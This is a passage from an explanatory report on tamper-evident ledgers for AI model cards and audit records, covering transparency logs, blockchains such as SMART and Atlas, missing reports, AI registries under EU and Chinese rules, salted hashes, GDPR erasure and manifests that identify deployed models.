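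Witnesses need few resources to run because they don't read the entries. Transparency.dev reported that volunteers around the world were hosting 15 small devices built for this purpose. But one team at Google, TrustFabric, was responsible for the whole network, so the devices may not amount to 15 independent witnesses.

### Four kinds of ledger

Many developers already use Git, a version-control system in which each saved version includes the hash of the one before. A developer could keep its model cards in a Git repository, sign every version and send the latest hash to an outside timestamp service, which returns a signed statement that the hash existed at that time. This costs almost nothing. But a timestamp doesn't show that no other version existed. The developer could obtain timestamps for two versions of a card in March, one with a warning and one without, and in July present whichever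 suited it.

Outsiders who keep copies of the repository can prevent this, but the tools don't always make that easy. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) argues that LakeFS, which applies Git's approach to datasets, suits an organisation managing its own data but doesn't help later recipients check where the data came from.

Atlas is a transparency log for the stages of a model's life, from data preparation to deployment. At each step, software at the company training the model hashes every dataset and model file used or produced. It then signs a record of the step that includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so an auditor can trace a finished model back to its training data. The records go into an append-only Merkle tree, which Spoczynski and colleagues built by extending Rekor, an existing log for signed software. Atlas also uses special hardware to protect each step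 while it runs.

In preliminary tests on two language models, Atlas added less than 8% overhead to training, mostly from producing the records. The design protects against dishonest computing companies, model-sharing sites and developers. It assumes that the log's operator is honest, even though it anticipates that companies selling models might operate logs. A developer that ran its own log could present a split view, which readers would need witnesses to detect.

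Transparency logs have been in use for over a decade. Blauzvern's *The Architecture of Accountability* lists logs for website certificates, for the firmware of Google's Pixel phones and for the encryption keys of WhatsApp and Signal users, but lists AI models as a future use. Valsorda added a log and witnesses to an existing server in fewer than 500 lines of code.

In a **permissioned blockchain**, only known members can take part, and each holds a copy of the ledger. FICO chose this design for its development records. In a common version, members vote on each new entry, and the ledger stays reliable as long as fewer than a third of them are dishonest. A ledger shared by a developer, two hospitals and a regulator would therefore stay reliable with one dishonest member. Members can keep entries confidential from outsiders, which helps protect trade secrets, but they must agree on who can join,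 and each has to run a server. If one company ran all the servers, its administrators could replace every copy at once.

On a public blockchain, anyone can read the entries and help maintain the network. Lohachab and colleagues tested SMART on such a network. The software can also run on a single computer for an institution's internal records, but then one party would again hold all the records.

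*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that Bitcoin has gone well over a decade without a major outage, but that other blockchains have had several. It also repeats the criticism that many projects are "decentralized in name only", and points out that blockchains don't keep data confidential by default. Digital Bazaar, which has designed its own event log, says that networks secured by deposits of money can concentrate power among the largest depositors.

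Most readers query a company's copy of a blockchain instead of running their own, and the company could give a false answer. A careful auditor would query two unrelated companies and compare the answers, much as the hospital and the regulator could compare checkpoints.

| Ledger | Who must be honest | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed repository with timestamps | The timestamp service, and outsiders who keep copies | Almost nothing | The developer keeps two histories |
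| Transparency log with witnesses | Enough of the witnesses | A server, and people to read the entries | The operator controls too many witnesses |
| Permissioned blockchain | More than two-thirds of the members, in common versions | A server for each member and agreed rules | The members collude, or one company runs them all |
| Public blockchain | Most of the network, and the administrators of the contract | A fee for each entry | An outage, higher fees or misuse of administrator powers |

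A system can also combine designs. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, collect many log entries in a Merkle tree and put only its root on a blockchain. The blockchain stores the same small amount of data for ten entries as for ten million. But a smart contract with access only to the root can't check whether each approval came from an account with the reviewer's role.

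For a few hundred cards and quarterly reports a year, a transparency log with independent witnesses would make later changes about as easy to detect as a public blockchain would, and it would be simpler to run. SMART's main advantage is that its contracts reject actions by the wrong account before they enter the record. With an ordinary log, the operator would have to enforce this rule, and auditors would check for violations afterwards.

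### When an audited database is enough

Lohachab and colleagues intend the blockchain for cases where one party writes the documents, another runs the computers and a third relies on the record. If a hospital keeps a list of models only for its own staff, it fills all three roles itself, so an ordinary database with backups is enough.

A database can also be enough when outsiders use the record, if its administrators have nothing to gain from changing it. For example, McKernon and colleagues proposed a national registry that the government would run, so a developer could not rewrite last year's entry after an accident. Someone who distrusted the government would still want a shared ledger.

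An outside auditor can receive a full copy of the database every week and compare copies to see whether an administrator has changed an old approval. This method depends on one auditor being honest and careful, and it misses an entry that someone adds and deletes between copies. If readers trust the auditor and a week's delay does no harm, a blockchain would add expense for little benefit.

### SMART's security tests

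Lohachab and colleagues ran 748 successful transactions on the Polygon Amoy test network. They also tried actions from accounts without the required role, and the contracts rejected these attempts. For one published card, they reconstructed four actions by three accounts directly from the blockchain, without using SMART's own servers, as an outside auditor would want to do.

In a conventional system, one operator runs the application, the database and the logs. That operator could delete the audit trail, rewrite an old claim or forge a withdrawal. In a comparison of possible attacks, SMART prevented all three.

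They also tested five attacks by a privileged operator of SMART itself, and the contracts blocked four. In the fifth, the operator gave another account a role it should not have had and used that account to forge an action. The blockchain publicly recorded that the operator had granted the role, but an auditor who looked only at the card's history would see a valid approval. The auditor would also need to check who granted the reviewer's role and when.

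Lohachab and colleagues designed the system, chose the attacks and ran the tests, so the results are weaker evidence than an independent team's attempt to break it would be. The conventional system was also a weak baseline. A database whose operator sent a daily hash to an outside auditor would also have revealed a deleted or rewritten entry, but they didn't include one in the comparison.

### The cost of an entry

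Blockchains such as Polygon and Ethereum measure the work involved in a transaction in units called *gas*. Storing data costs more gas than simple arithmetic, and the user pays a fee equal to the amount of gas times its current price. In SMART's tests, the median cost of an operation ranged from 352,722 gas for approving a card to 852,399 for revising one. A card that passes review without changes needs four operations:

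| Operation | Median gas |
|---|---|
| Create | 653,345 |
| Submit | 381,906 |
| Validate | 352,722 |
| Publish | 752,306 |
| Total | 2,140,279 |

Lohachab and colleagues do not give the cost in money. If one unit of gas cost 100 billionths of a coin and a coin were worth $0.20, the four operations would cost 0.214 coins, or about 4 cents. The fee is proportional to the gas price, so at a hundred times that price, publishing the card would cost about $4.

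If the reviewer asks for changes, the request and the revision add 1,298,457 gas, or 61%. The card's length has little effect on gas use because the blockchain stores only the card's hash. At any of these prices, an hour of the reviewer's time would cost far more than the fees.

SMART can pay the fees from a central account, so reviewers don't have to own cryptocurrency. If the hospital managing this account let it run out of money, reviewers without their own cryptocurrency could not add entries, though everyone could still read the old ones.

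### Stolen keys and administrators' powers

A thief who copies a reviewer's secret key can approve a model card, and the ledger will record the approval as the reviewer's. SMART's separate roles limit the damage, since the reviewer's key can't be used to publish the card. A stolen publisher's key is more dangerous because withdrawal is final, and the thief could withdraw every card the publisher had released.

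The ledger's order of entries shows which approvals were recorded before a signing key was stolen. If the reviewer reports on 10 May that someone stole the key on 1 May, everyone can still trust the approvals entered in April. With signed files alone, the thief could sign a new approval and date it April, and nobody could tell it from a real one.

But the reviewer has to notice the theft first. As Transparency.dev points out for a log of software signatures, only the owner of an identity can tell whether a signature made in its name is genuine. Each hospital and reviewer should therefore have software that monitors the ledger and alerts them to any entry under their name.

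In the fifth attack on SMART, the administrator used a power that the system provides, so the attack needed no theft. Requiring signatures from administrators at two organisations would make such an attack harder. So would a delay of, say, three days before a new role takes effect, which would give others time to object. Both measures would also slow down an honest administrator replacing a reviewer who had left.

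Administrators may also be able to replace the rules for approving a model card. Nobody can edit a smart contract once it is on the blockchain, but programmers often place a second contract in front of it that forwards each request. Whoever controls the forwarding contract can direct requests to new code, which might let a developer approve its own card. The old entries would survive, but "validated" would mean something different in later ones. An auditor should find out who can make such a change and record which version of the code was in use at each approval.

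### Lost files and exposed data

SMART's blockchain holds only a card's address and hash. If the company storing the card closes or the developer stops paying it, the card is lost, and nobody can rebuild it from the hash. An auditor would still know that someone had approved a card on a certain date, but not what was in it.

The auditor also couldn't tell accidental loss from concealment. Valsorda faced this problem because his server logs only hashes of users' encryption keys. If the server lost an original key, the loss would look the same as a refusal to show a malicious one. His program therefore saves the original key before adding its hash to the log.

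For model cards, the simplest protection is for the developer, the reviewer and each hospital to keep a copy. Anyone can later check a copy, whoever supplies it, by comparing its hash with the one on the ledger.

Keeping the files off the ledger helps when they contain personal data, because a hospital can delete an incident report from storage but could never remove it from a public blockchain. Even a hash can reveal a secret that is easy to guess. If a report identified a patient by the hash of a ten-digit number, anyone could hash all ten billion possible numbers and find the match. Valsorda avoids this problem with email addresses by using a function that only the holder of a secret key can compute. A hospital could do the same, or leave out patients' identifiers.

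### Signatures that must outlast their algorithms

A lawsuit in 2036 might depend on an approval that a reviewer signed in 2026. By 2036, researchers may have found a way to forge the type of signature the reviewer used.

Old evidence can remain useful even if the signature algorithm is later broken. A forger in 2036 could produce a false approval dated 2026, but could not insert it into a Merkle tree whose root other people had saved in 2026. Witnesses' signatures would help less if they used the same algorithm, because the forger could invent a whole log, sign it in the witnesses' names and present it as the original. To detect this, readers would need to compare the log with a root that somebody had saved at the time.

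If a ledger uses a broken hash function, a matching hash is weaker evidence that a file is the one originally recorded. In 2017, researchers produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function that many Git repositories still use. A developer who could do the same with model cards could have a reviewer approve one card and later show customers another with the same hash.

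The operator can prevent both problems by renewing the evidence before the old algorithms fail. It hashes all the original files with a newer function, puts those hashes and the old root into a new log, and asks the witnesses to sign the new root with a newer algorithm. If it waits until the old algorithms have failed, nobody can be sure that the files are the original ones. Renewal can't recover a card that has already disappeared from storage.

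There may be little time for renewal. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) supported a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and to finish critical systems earlier. An organisation that starts a ledger of model cards now should plan for a similar change.

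New algorithms can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The attack affected no system in everyday use, but a ledger that had adopted HAWK early would have needed to migrate again.

Designers disagree about how to prepare for an algorithm's failure. Laurie and colleagues let each log choose from an official list of algorithms, which others can extend. Sigsum supports only a fixed set, so programmers have fewer options to get wrong. If one of those algorithms failed, however, the whole system would need a new version. A hospital using a public blockchain relies on the network's signature algorithm, so it has to wait for the network to adopt a new one or keep a separately signed copy of its records in the meantime.

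## What can be missing from the ledger

Every entry in the COPD predictor's ledger could be genuine even if half of the model's history were missing. Merkle proofs show that nobody has changed or removed an entry, but they can't show that the developer filed everything it should have. A ledger is *unaltered* if its entries are the same as when people filed them. It is *complete* if it has an entry for every event that someone had a duty to report. If no rule required monitoring reports, a ledger without any would be complete but not very useful.

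### Four kinds of omission

| Omission | Example | What a reader of the ledger sees |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered model | A hospital's own staff build a second predictor and never file a card for it | Nothing |
| Unfiled test | The developer tests the COPD predictor at ten hospitals and files only the best result | One good result |
| Unreported incident | A doctor relies on a low prediction, the patient has a flare-up, and nobody reports it | A low number of incidents |
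| Late report | The hospital files a poor report only after it has replaced the model | A gap, then a report on a model no longer in use |

An unfiled test is especially misleading because the result the developer does file is true. Suppose the predictor's real AUROC is 0.70 everywhere, and the developer tests it at each of ten hospitals on 600 patients, 60 of whom have a flare-up. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives each result a standard error of about 0.039. The best of the ten results is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. If the developer files only that result, a reviewer who repeats the calculation will find no mistake.

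### Serial numbers and deadlines

A gap in a series of numbers can reveal an omission. If a hospital has filed monitoring reports 1, 2 and 4, a reader knows to ask for report 3. The ledger's own numbering doesn't reveal omissions, because an item gets a number only when someone files it. SMART's tokens 641 and 642 are consecutive, but a model that the developer never filed would have no token.

Prediction numbers are more useful when software assigns them before anyone knows the result, for instance when MedLog creates its record of a run. If the quarter's first prediction was number 4,001 and its last was 4,600, a report that covers only 570 predictions leaves 30 that need an explanation. The hospital could still run a second copy of the model without logging, and those predictions would leave no gap in the numbers.

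An outside body could number tests in a similar way by holding the test data and counting each attempt. The developer could then not present its tenth attempt as its first, although it could practise on its own data beforehand.

Deadlines let people notice missing reports. If a hospital's report is due on 30 April 2027 and the ledger has none on 1 May, anyone can see that it is late without access to the hospital's computers. For this to work, the ledger has to show when the hospital started using the model and when it stopped. Deadlines don't help with unregistered models, because those models have none.

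A timestamp shows only when the hospital filed a report. A hospital that learned of an injury in March could report it in June and claim to have just found out. An investigator would need other evidence, such as the patient's letter of complaint, to disprove that claim.

Reporting deadlines achieve little if nobody enforces them. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to submit their results to a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in the Lancet in 2020 that 4,209 trials had been due to report. Sponsors had met the deadline for 40.9% of them and had submitted results, on time or late, for 63.8%. Outsiders could use the register to identify the roughly 1,500 trials with overdue results, but they could not make the sponsors submit them.

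### Test plans filed before the results

A clinical trial can measure dozens of outcomes, such as deaths, days in hospital and blood pressure. If researchers choose which ones to publish after seeing the data, they can make a useless treatment look good. Trial registers are meant to prevent this by requiring researchers to list their outcomes in a dated public entry at the start.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues checked how well researchers kept to these lists. They took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015, and compared each article with the protocol from before the trial, or with the registry entry if they could not find one. If the entry had since changed, they looked up the older version in the register's archive.

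The team found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes, the ones that matter most to a trial's conclusion, and 55% of the secondary ones. The articles also added 365 outcomes without disclosing that they were new, more than five per trial. The team counted a change as correct if the article declared it, because researchers often have good reasons to change a plan.

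The team then sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA rejected all 31 letters sent to them. The Lancet published 16 of its 20, after an average of 150 days. All five journals were listed as endorsing the reporting standard that the articles had not met.

Nobody could have shown that the outcomes had changed without the earlier plans. But the comparison took one to seven hours per trial, and the team couldn't make journals publish corrections. The study also didn't measure how often the changes made a treatment look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review that drew on eight studies of this question. Those studies found that switching outcomes favoured statistically significant results in half the trials.

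The COPD predictor's developer could likewise file a plan naming the ten hospitals, the dates and the performance measures. If it later published results from only one hospital, readers would know that nine were missing and could ask why.

However, the developer could run the tests in secret, find the hospital with the best result and then file a plan to test the model there. This would be hard with a clinical trial, which has to recruit patients and usually needs approval from an ethics committee. Running a model on old hospital records might take an afternoon and leave no trace outside the company.

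Testing the model only on patients who visit after the filing date would prevent this, since nobody could know their outcomes in advance. The COPD predictor looks twelve months ahead, so this would delay its result by at least a year. An outside body could produce a result sooner by testing the model on records it already held and had kept from the developer.

### Incident reports from users

Hospitals and developers may be reluctant to report incidents that make them look bad, so the ledger should also accept reports from doctors and patients. McKernon and colleagues describe a precedent in the FDA's MAUDE database, where healthcare professionals and consumers, as well as manufacturers, report harm from medical devices.

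Two separate sources also let auditors estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose a hospital reports 20 incidents, doctors and patients report 15, and 6 appear on both lists. Doctors and patients reported 6 of the hospital's 20, or 30%. If they report 30% of all incidents, the total is 15 / 0.30 = 50. The two lists together contain 29 different incidents, so about 21 would be missing from both.

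The estimate assumes that an incident's presence on one list doesn't make it more likely to be on the other. But a death is more likely than a minor error to appear on both. This increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. With only six shared incidents, the estimate is also very rough.

Neither list will include harm that nobody connects with the model. A patient, for example, may not know that the hospital uses one. An open reporting channel will also attract mistaken and malicious reports. The ledger should therefore separate reported incidents from confirmed ones, especially if nobody can remove a false accusation.

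### Refusing to use anything unlogged

A stricter remedy is to make anything outside the ledger useless. Web browsers do this with website certificates, which certificate authorities issue after checking who controls a site. If an authority mistakenly issued a certificate for google.com to someone else, that person could use it to impersonate Google. Chrome therefore requires evidence of logging for publicly trusted certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and shows a warning instead of the page if the evidence is missing. Apple introduced a similar rule later that year, and Firefox did so in 2025.

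Chrome had begun in January 2015 with one class of certificates, and this soon exposed a serious failure. That September, Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had never requested, issued by Symantec, one of the largest authorities. Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates issued without the site owners' knowledge. In October, Ryan Sleevi of Google wrote that Google had found several more questionable certificates in a few minutes, using only the logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

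The logs had exposed errors missing from Symantec's first report, and Google had the power to penalize the company. Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. After further problems, Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates altogether in 2018.

Logging still depends on someone checking the entries. In September 2025, the internet company Cloudflare disclosed that a certificate authority called Fina had issued twelve certificates for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1 without permission, starting in February 2024. Entries in the public logs could have alerted Cloudflare much earlier, but its monitoring missed them.

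This system would be hard to copy for AI models because no programs control access to them the way a few browsers control access to most websites. A hospital could configure its server to run only models with a published card in the ledger, but its administrators could turn the check off. A developer could also use an unlogged model internally. McKernon and colleagues proposed a legal substitute, in which companies that use the most capable models would have to verify that the developer had registered them. Developers that failed to comply would face fines based on their turnover.

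Errors in AI records are also harder to recognise than wrongly issued certificates. Google knew at once that the google.com certificate was wrong because it knew which certificates it had requested, but nobody can tell from a model card that an AUROC of 0.83 should be 0.63.

Finally, browsers can reject an unlogged certificate because a website has to present its certificate to be trusted, but people can use a model without anyone presenting its failed tests or incidents. A hospital that refused unregistered models would address only the first kind of omission in the table. It could also refuse models with overdue reports, but it could tell that a report was overdue only if the ledger already recorded a duty to file it.

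Medical journals can refuse to publish unregistered trials. AI developers usually publish test results on their own websites, so no editor can require them to register a plan first.

### Who has to register AI systems

McKernon and colleagues found in a September 2024 survey that some countries were taking early steps towards registries for the most capable models, but that reporting duties were much weaker than in other industries. To reduce paperwork, their own proposal would have let developers group models into families and keep information up to date only for the most capable ones. A weaker model that many more people used might then have had no current entry.

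The European Union has chosen to register AI systems by use. *Article 49* of the EU AI Act requires providers to register high-risk systems in an EU database before selling them or putting them into service. This applies to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. Public authorities that use such systems must also register their use. *Article 71* makes the European Commission responsible for setting up the database.

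Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 131*, a private bank that uses a credit-scoring system may register voluntarily but doesn't have to. The public could therefore learn that a system exists without learning which banks use it. The recital also calls for the register to be free to the public, searchable by keyword and machine-readable. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, providers will need to supply the system's instructions for use and a declaration that it complies with the Act, but neither document is a history of incidents or failed tests.

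The database has large gaps by design. A real version of the COPD predictor would probably not appear in it, because high-risk medical devices generally come under a different part of the Act, and separate device rules govern their registration. General-purpose chat models don't have to appear there as models either. Systems for the police, migration and border control go in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Safety systems for critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, go in national databases. A member of the public who can't find a police system can't tell whether it is in the restricted section or was never registered.

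A provider can also decide that a system with a listed use is not high-risk. In its 2025 package of amendments, the Commission proposed letting such providers skip registration. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* describes a letter from 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals objecting that a company could then avoid one of the Act's main transparency measures just by declaring its system low-risk.

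The final law still requires providers to file an entry, but the European Union removed the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available. The entry still has to state which exemption the provider is using. National authorities can ask for the provider's full assessment, but outsiders won't be able to see why the provider thinks the exemption applies.

As of December 2026, the public cannot yet search the database. Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported that the Commission would establish it only in the second half of 2027. The EU AI Act's *Article 113*, as amended, postpones most of the rules for high-risk systems but not the duty to register under Article 49, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so a provider could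 argue that it has nothing to register yet.

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If a company sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, just before the rules for such tools apply, it can keep selling the same design afterwards without registering it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* quotes Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warning that the exemption gives companies a reason to launch their riskiest systems early.

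China already has a national register of generative AI services. Since August 2023, providers have had to register with the authorities any service that could influence public opinion before offering it to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China announced that 346 services had completed this process by the end of March 2025. Its published list names each service and its provider but omits the safety assessments, so readers can't use it to check how a registered chatbot performed.

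### Keeping entries secret

A complete ledger would contain trade secrets, details of security flaws and information about patients. If every entry became public, developers and hospitals would have a strong reason to file less. Keeping some entries confidential can therefore make the ledger more complete.

A developer can keep a document private and file only its hash, so that an auditor can later check the document against it. But outsiders can guess the contents of a short or predictable document from its hash, just as they could guess a patient's number from its hash.

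Suppose a safety test gives a whole-number score from 0 to 100, and the developer files the hash of the score. A competitor can hash all 101 possible scores in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. This also works on a ten-page report if the competitor knows the template and can fill in everything except the score.

To prevent this, the developer can add a *salt*, a long random number that it keeps secret:

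entry = H(salt, score)

A salt of 32 bytes has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many to try. A four-digit salt would be almost useless, since 101 possible scores × 10,000 salts is only about a million combinations. The developer also needs a new salt for each entry. If it reused one, equal scores would produce the same hash, and anyone who learned the salt could guess every score.

To prove the score later, the developer gives the auditor both the score and the salt. The developer can't substitute a different score, because the hash wouldn't match. But it could file the salted hashes of three scores, 62, 75 and 91, and later reveal only the 91. Each hidden entry therefore needs a public label identifying the model and the test, and a deadline for the developer to show an auditor the contents.

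Access could also depend on role. The public might see model cards and approvals, while hospitals also see full monitoring reports and regulators see incident files. *Blockchain and Internet of Medical Things for Resilient Healthcare* (Di Grezia, Clemente and colleagues, 2026), a review of 127 studies, found that medical projects often favour permissioned blockchains because these can restrict who sees which transactions. The projects generally keep clinical data in ordinary storage and put hashes and access records on the blockchain.

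Di Grezia and colleagues caution that this arrangement doesn't make a system private or lawful by itself. Privacy and legality also depend on the security of the ordinary storage, how well people protect their keys and how much the blockchain entries reveal. A competitor who saw a public entry labelled "incident report" would learn that something had gone wrong, even if the report itself was secret.

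But if the entry were hidden completely, outsiders could not tell a restricted report from a missing one, as with the EU's secret section. A reasonable compromise would be to show the number, type and date of every restricted entry, along with its salted hash. A journalist could then see that the hospital had filed four incident reports and ask the regulator whether it had read them.

### Deleting personal data

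The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, to have an organisation erase data about them. This right conflicts with a ledger whose entries nobody can remove.

On 7 July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). In them, the EDPB warns that organisations can't use technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. If a blockchain's designers provided no way to delete data, complying might mean deleting the whole chain. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) also rejected the view that a blockchain's permanence overrides the GDPR, and declined to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant.

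The usual solution is to keep personal data off the ledger. A hospital would store the incident report and its salt on its own system and put only the salted hash on the ledger. If the patient had a right to erasure, the hospital would delete the report and the salt. The hash would remain, so the proofs for other entries would still work, but nobody should be able to connect the hash to the patient.

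The EDPB accepts the reasoning behind this method but attaches conditions. A salted hash still counts as personal data while the hospital holds the original. An unsalted hash generally doesn't protect the data enough on a public blockchain. Encrypted personal data is also still personal data, and someone may eventually break the encryption.

The guidelines are not entirely consistent on hashing personal data. One passage recommends hashes made with a secret key when personal data has to go on a blockchain, while a later one advises against recording personal data there even in hashed form. The safest reading is that a hospital should keep personal data off the ledger where possible, and otherwise record only a salted or keyed hash of it.

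Deletion also conflicts with completeness. If a hospital deletes an incident report, an auditor may not be able to tell whether the hospital was respecting a patient's rights or hiding a mistake. The hospital could reduce this problem by splitting each report into two files, one describing the incident, the model version and the hospital's response, and the other holding the patient's details. After a request for erasure, the hospital would delete only the second file and add an entry with the date and reason. The incident would still be counted.

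The first file might still identify someone. In a small town, neighbours could recognise the patient from "an 84-year-old outpatient had a flare-up in May after a low prediction". If the developer and an auditor had kept the patient's details as a safeguard against loss, the hospital would need to make sure that they deleted their copies too. Patients' details, unlike model cards, should therefore be kept in as few places as possible.

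The EDPB prefers permissioned blockchains because they make it easier to establish who is responsible for the data. It would allow personal data on a public blockchain only if public access is necessary for the purpose of the processing. An organisation that wanted to put personal data on a public network like the one in SMART's trial could argue that outsiders need to read the record, but it would have to document why a less exposed system would not work. The EDPB recommends that organisations consider other tools if they don't need a blockchain's strong protection against changes.

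Reviewers have data protection rights too. A public key counts as personal data if someone could reasonably use it to identify a person, so a ledger that permanently links a named reviewer to every approval needs a justification. Accounts in the hospital's name, with the reviewer's name kept in a separate file, would be easier to defend. An auditor would then depend on the hospital to keep that file for as long as anyone might need to question the approval.

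## How to show which model a record describes

The hash in the COPD ledger identifies the card, but not the model. If the developer retrained the model without changing the card, every check on the ledger would still succeed. The record must therefore define the model precisely enough for an auditor to tell whether the model in use is the one the card describes.

### The parts of a deployed model

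A useful definition covers everything the operator controls that can change an answer:

| Part | What to record | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the files | The developer retrains the model |
| Numerical precision | Number format, such as 16-bit or 4-bit | The operator rounds the weights to save memory |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | Hash of the full text | A bank tells its assistant to recommend the bank's own mortgages |
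| Settings and software | Temperature, input processing, serving program | A new program cuts long questions short |
| Safeguards | Version of each filter and what it does | A filter starts to block medical questions |
| Routing | The rules and every model they can select | More questions go to a cheaper model |
| Tools | Name, version and permissions of each | The operator turns on web search |

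The operator can list these parts in one file, a *manifest*, and compute its hash. Two deployments run the same model version only if their manifests match exactly. Cards, monitoring reports and approvals can cite the manifest's hash. Confidential parts can appear in the manifest as salted hashes.

The COPD predictor would need a short manifest listing the weights, the code that computes its 12 inputs from hospital records, and any risk level at which the software alerts a doctor. If a programmer changed the code to count flare-ups over two years instead of one, many patients' predicted risks would change even though the weights stayed the same.

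If a chat assistant searches the web, its answers change as websites change, so the operator would have to save both the manifest and the pages the model read.

An auditor can also identify a model by how its developers made it. In *AI Model Passport*, Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues (2025) describe a digital identity for medical models that records how people collected, cleaned and labelled the data and how they trained the model. They used it for a model that outlines lesions in prostate scans, where the experience of the radiologists who marked the training images may affect the result. This history helps explain a model's faults. To save storage, however, the passport covers only the final model, so an auditor couldn't use it to find out how many versions the developer had tried and rejected.

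### Four changes to a model

A new system prompt can completely change a model's answers without changing its weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt three times in 2025. Two of the changes were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update. Each change would have altered the manifest's hash but not a record of the weights.

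*Quantization* rounds a model's weights so that it needs less memory. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B on 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. It scored 58.9% at 16-bit precision and 51.4% at 4-bit, although the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in. An operator can quantize a model while loading it without changing the original file or its hash, so the manifest has to state the precision separately.

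If a developer retrains a model and keeps its name, the weights and their hash change, but customers see only the name. Comparing the hashes would show that the weights changed, but not by how much.

A routing service uses more than one model, so a single set of weights doesn't fully describe it. Claude Fable 5, for example, passes some flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8. Suppose a service's main model answers 90% of test questions correctly and its fallback answers 70%. If the router sends 10% of questions to the fallback, the service would score 88%. If it began sending 40%, the score would fall to 82% although neither model had changed. The manifest therefore has to include the router's rules, and the log of each answer has to show which model wrote it.

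### Significant changes in law

By the manifest test, correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt creates a new version. The law is more selective.

Under the EU's AI Act, a *substantial modification* is a change that the provider did not plan in its first conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment, and a hospital that makes such a change itself can take on the provider's duties. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start are not substantial modifications.

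Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A new system prompt requires no training, so it could transform a chatbot's behaviour without coming near this threshold.

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to its intended use. An authorised predetermined change control plan exempts the changes it lists. Suppose the FDA had authorised a plan to retrain a real version of the COPD predictor each year on newer patients, provided that its AUROC stayed above 0.76 on a fixed test set. The manufacturer could release a retrained model that scored 0.77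 without a new submission, but the plan would not cover changing the model to diagnose asthma.

Both systems let a developer agree on changes in advance, and under both, a change's significance depends more on its effects than on which file it alters. Compressing the predictor might be insignificant if its accuracy held up, while a one-line prompt telling a hospital's note-taking assistant to suggest drug doses could give it a new purpose. The developer usually makes this judgment first, so a ledger should record a new hash for every change, along with a signed statement of whether the developer considers the change significant and why. SMART's successor entries could hold this statement. Without it, a developer that wrongly dismissed a change as minor would leave no record of that decision.

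### What a hash of the weights leaves open

An operator computes a hash from a model file, but customers receive only text from a server, so they can't use the hash to check which model produced it. The operator could publish the hash of one model and run another. If the weights are secret, outsiders can't even check that the hash belongs to a working model.

Signing a model's files solves part of the problem. Spoczynski and colleagues mention the OpenSSF Model Signing project, which lets developers do this. A hospital that downloads the COPD predictor can check the signature and hash before running the model on its own server. A bank that sends its customers' questions to a model on another company's server can't make this check, because it doesn't have the files.

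In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) treats the company that deploys a model as a possible adversary, separate from the developer, because it can lie about which model it runs. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use. The basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial production, but none was adequate against a state that controlled the servers.

There is evidence that some sellers substitute models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They identified 17 of these services used in 187 research papers. At three of the services, they tested 24 *endpoints*, the addresses through which a service offers a model. They compared the answers with fingerprints of known models, and 11 endpoints failed. On MedQA, a set of medical exam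 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's official service and about 37% through the shadow services.

A fingerprint match supports a claim about which model answered but doesn't prove it, and a low score could also come from an unreliable connection. Zhang and colleagues don't extend their results to the other 14 services. Even so, a researcher who used one of these endpoints might have published results about the wrong model.

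### Detecting changes from the answers

Early tests of whether a model had changed were too expensive to repeat often. For example, a 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou used thousands of questions.

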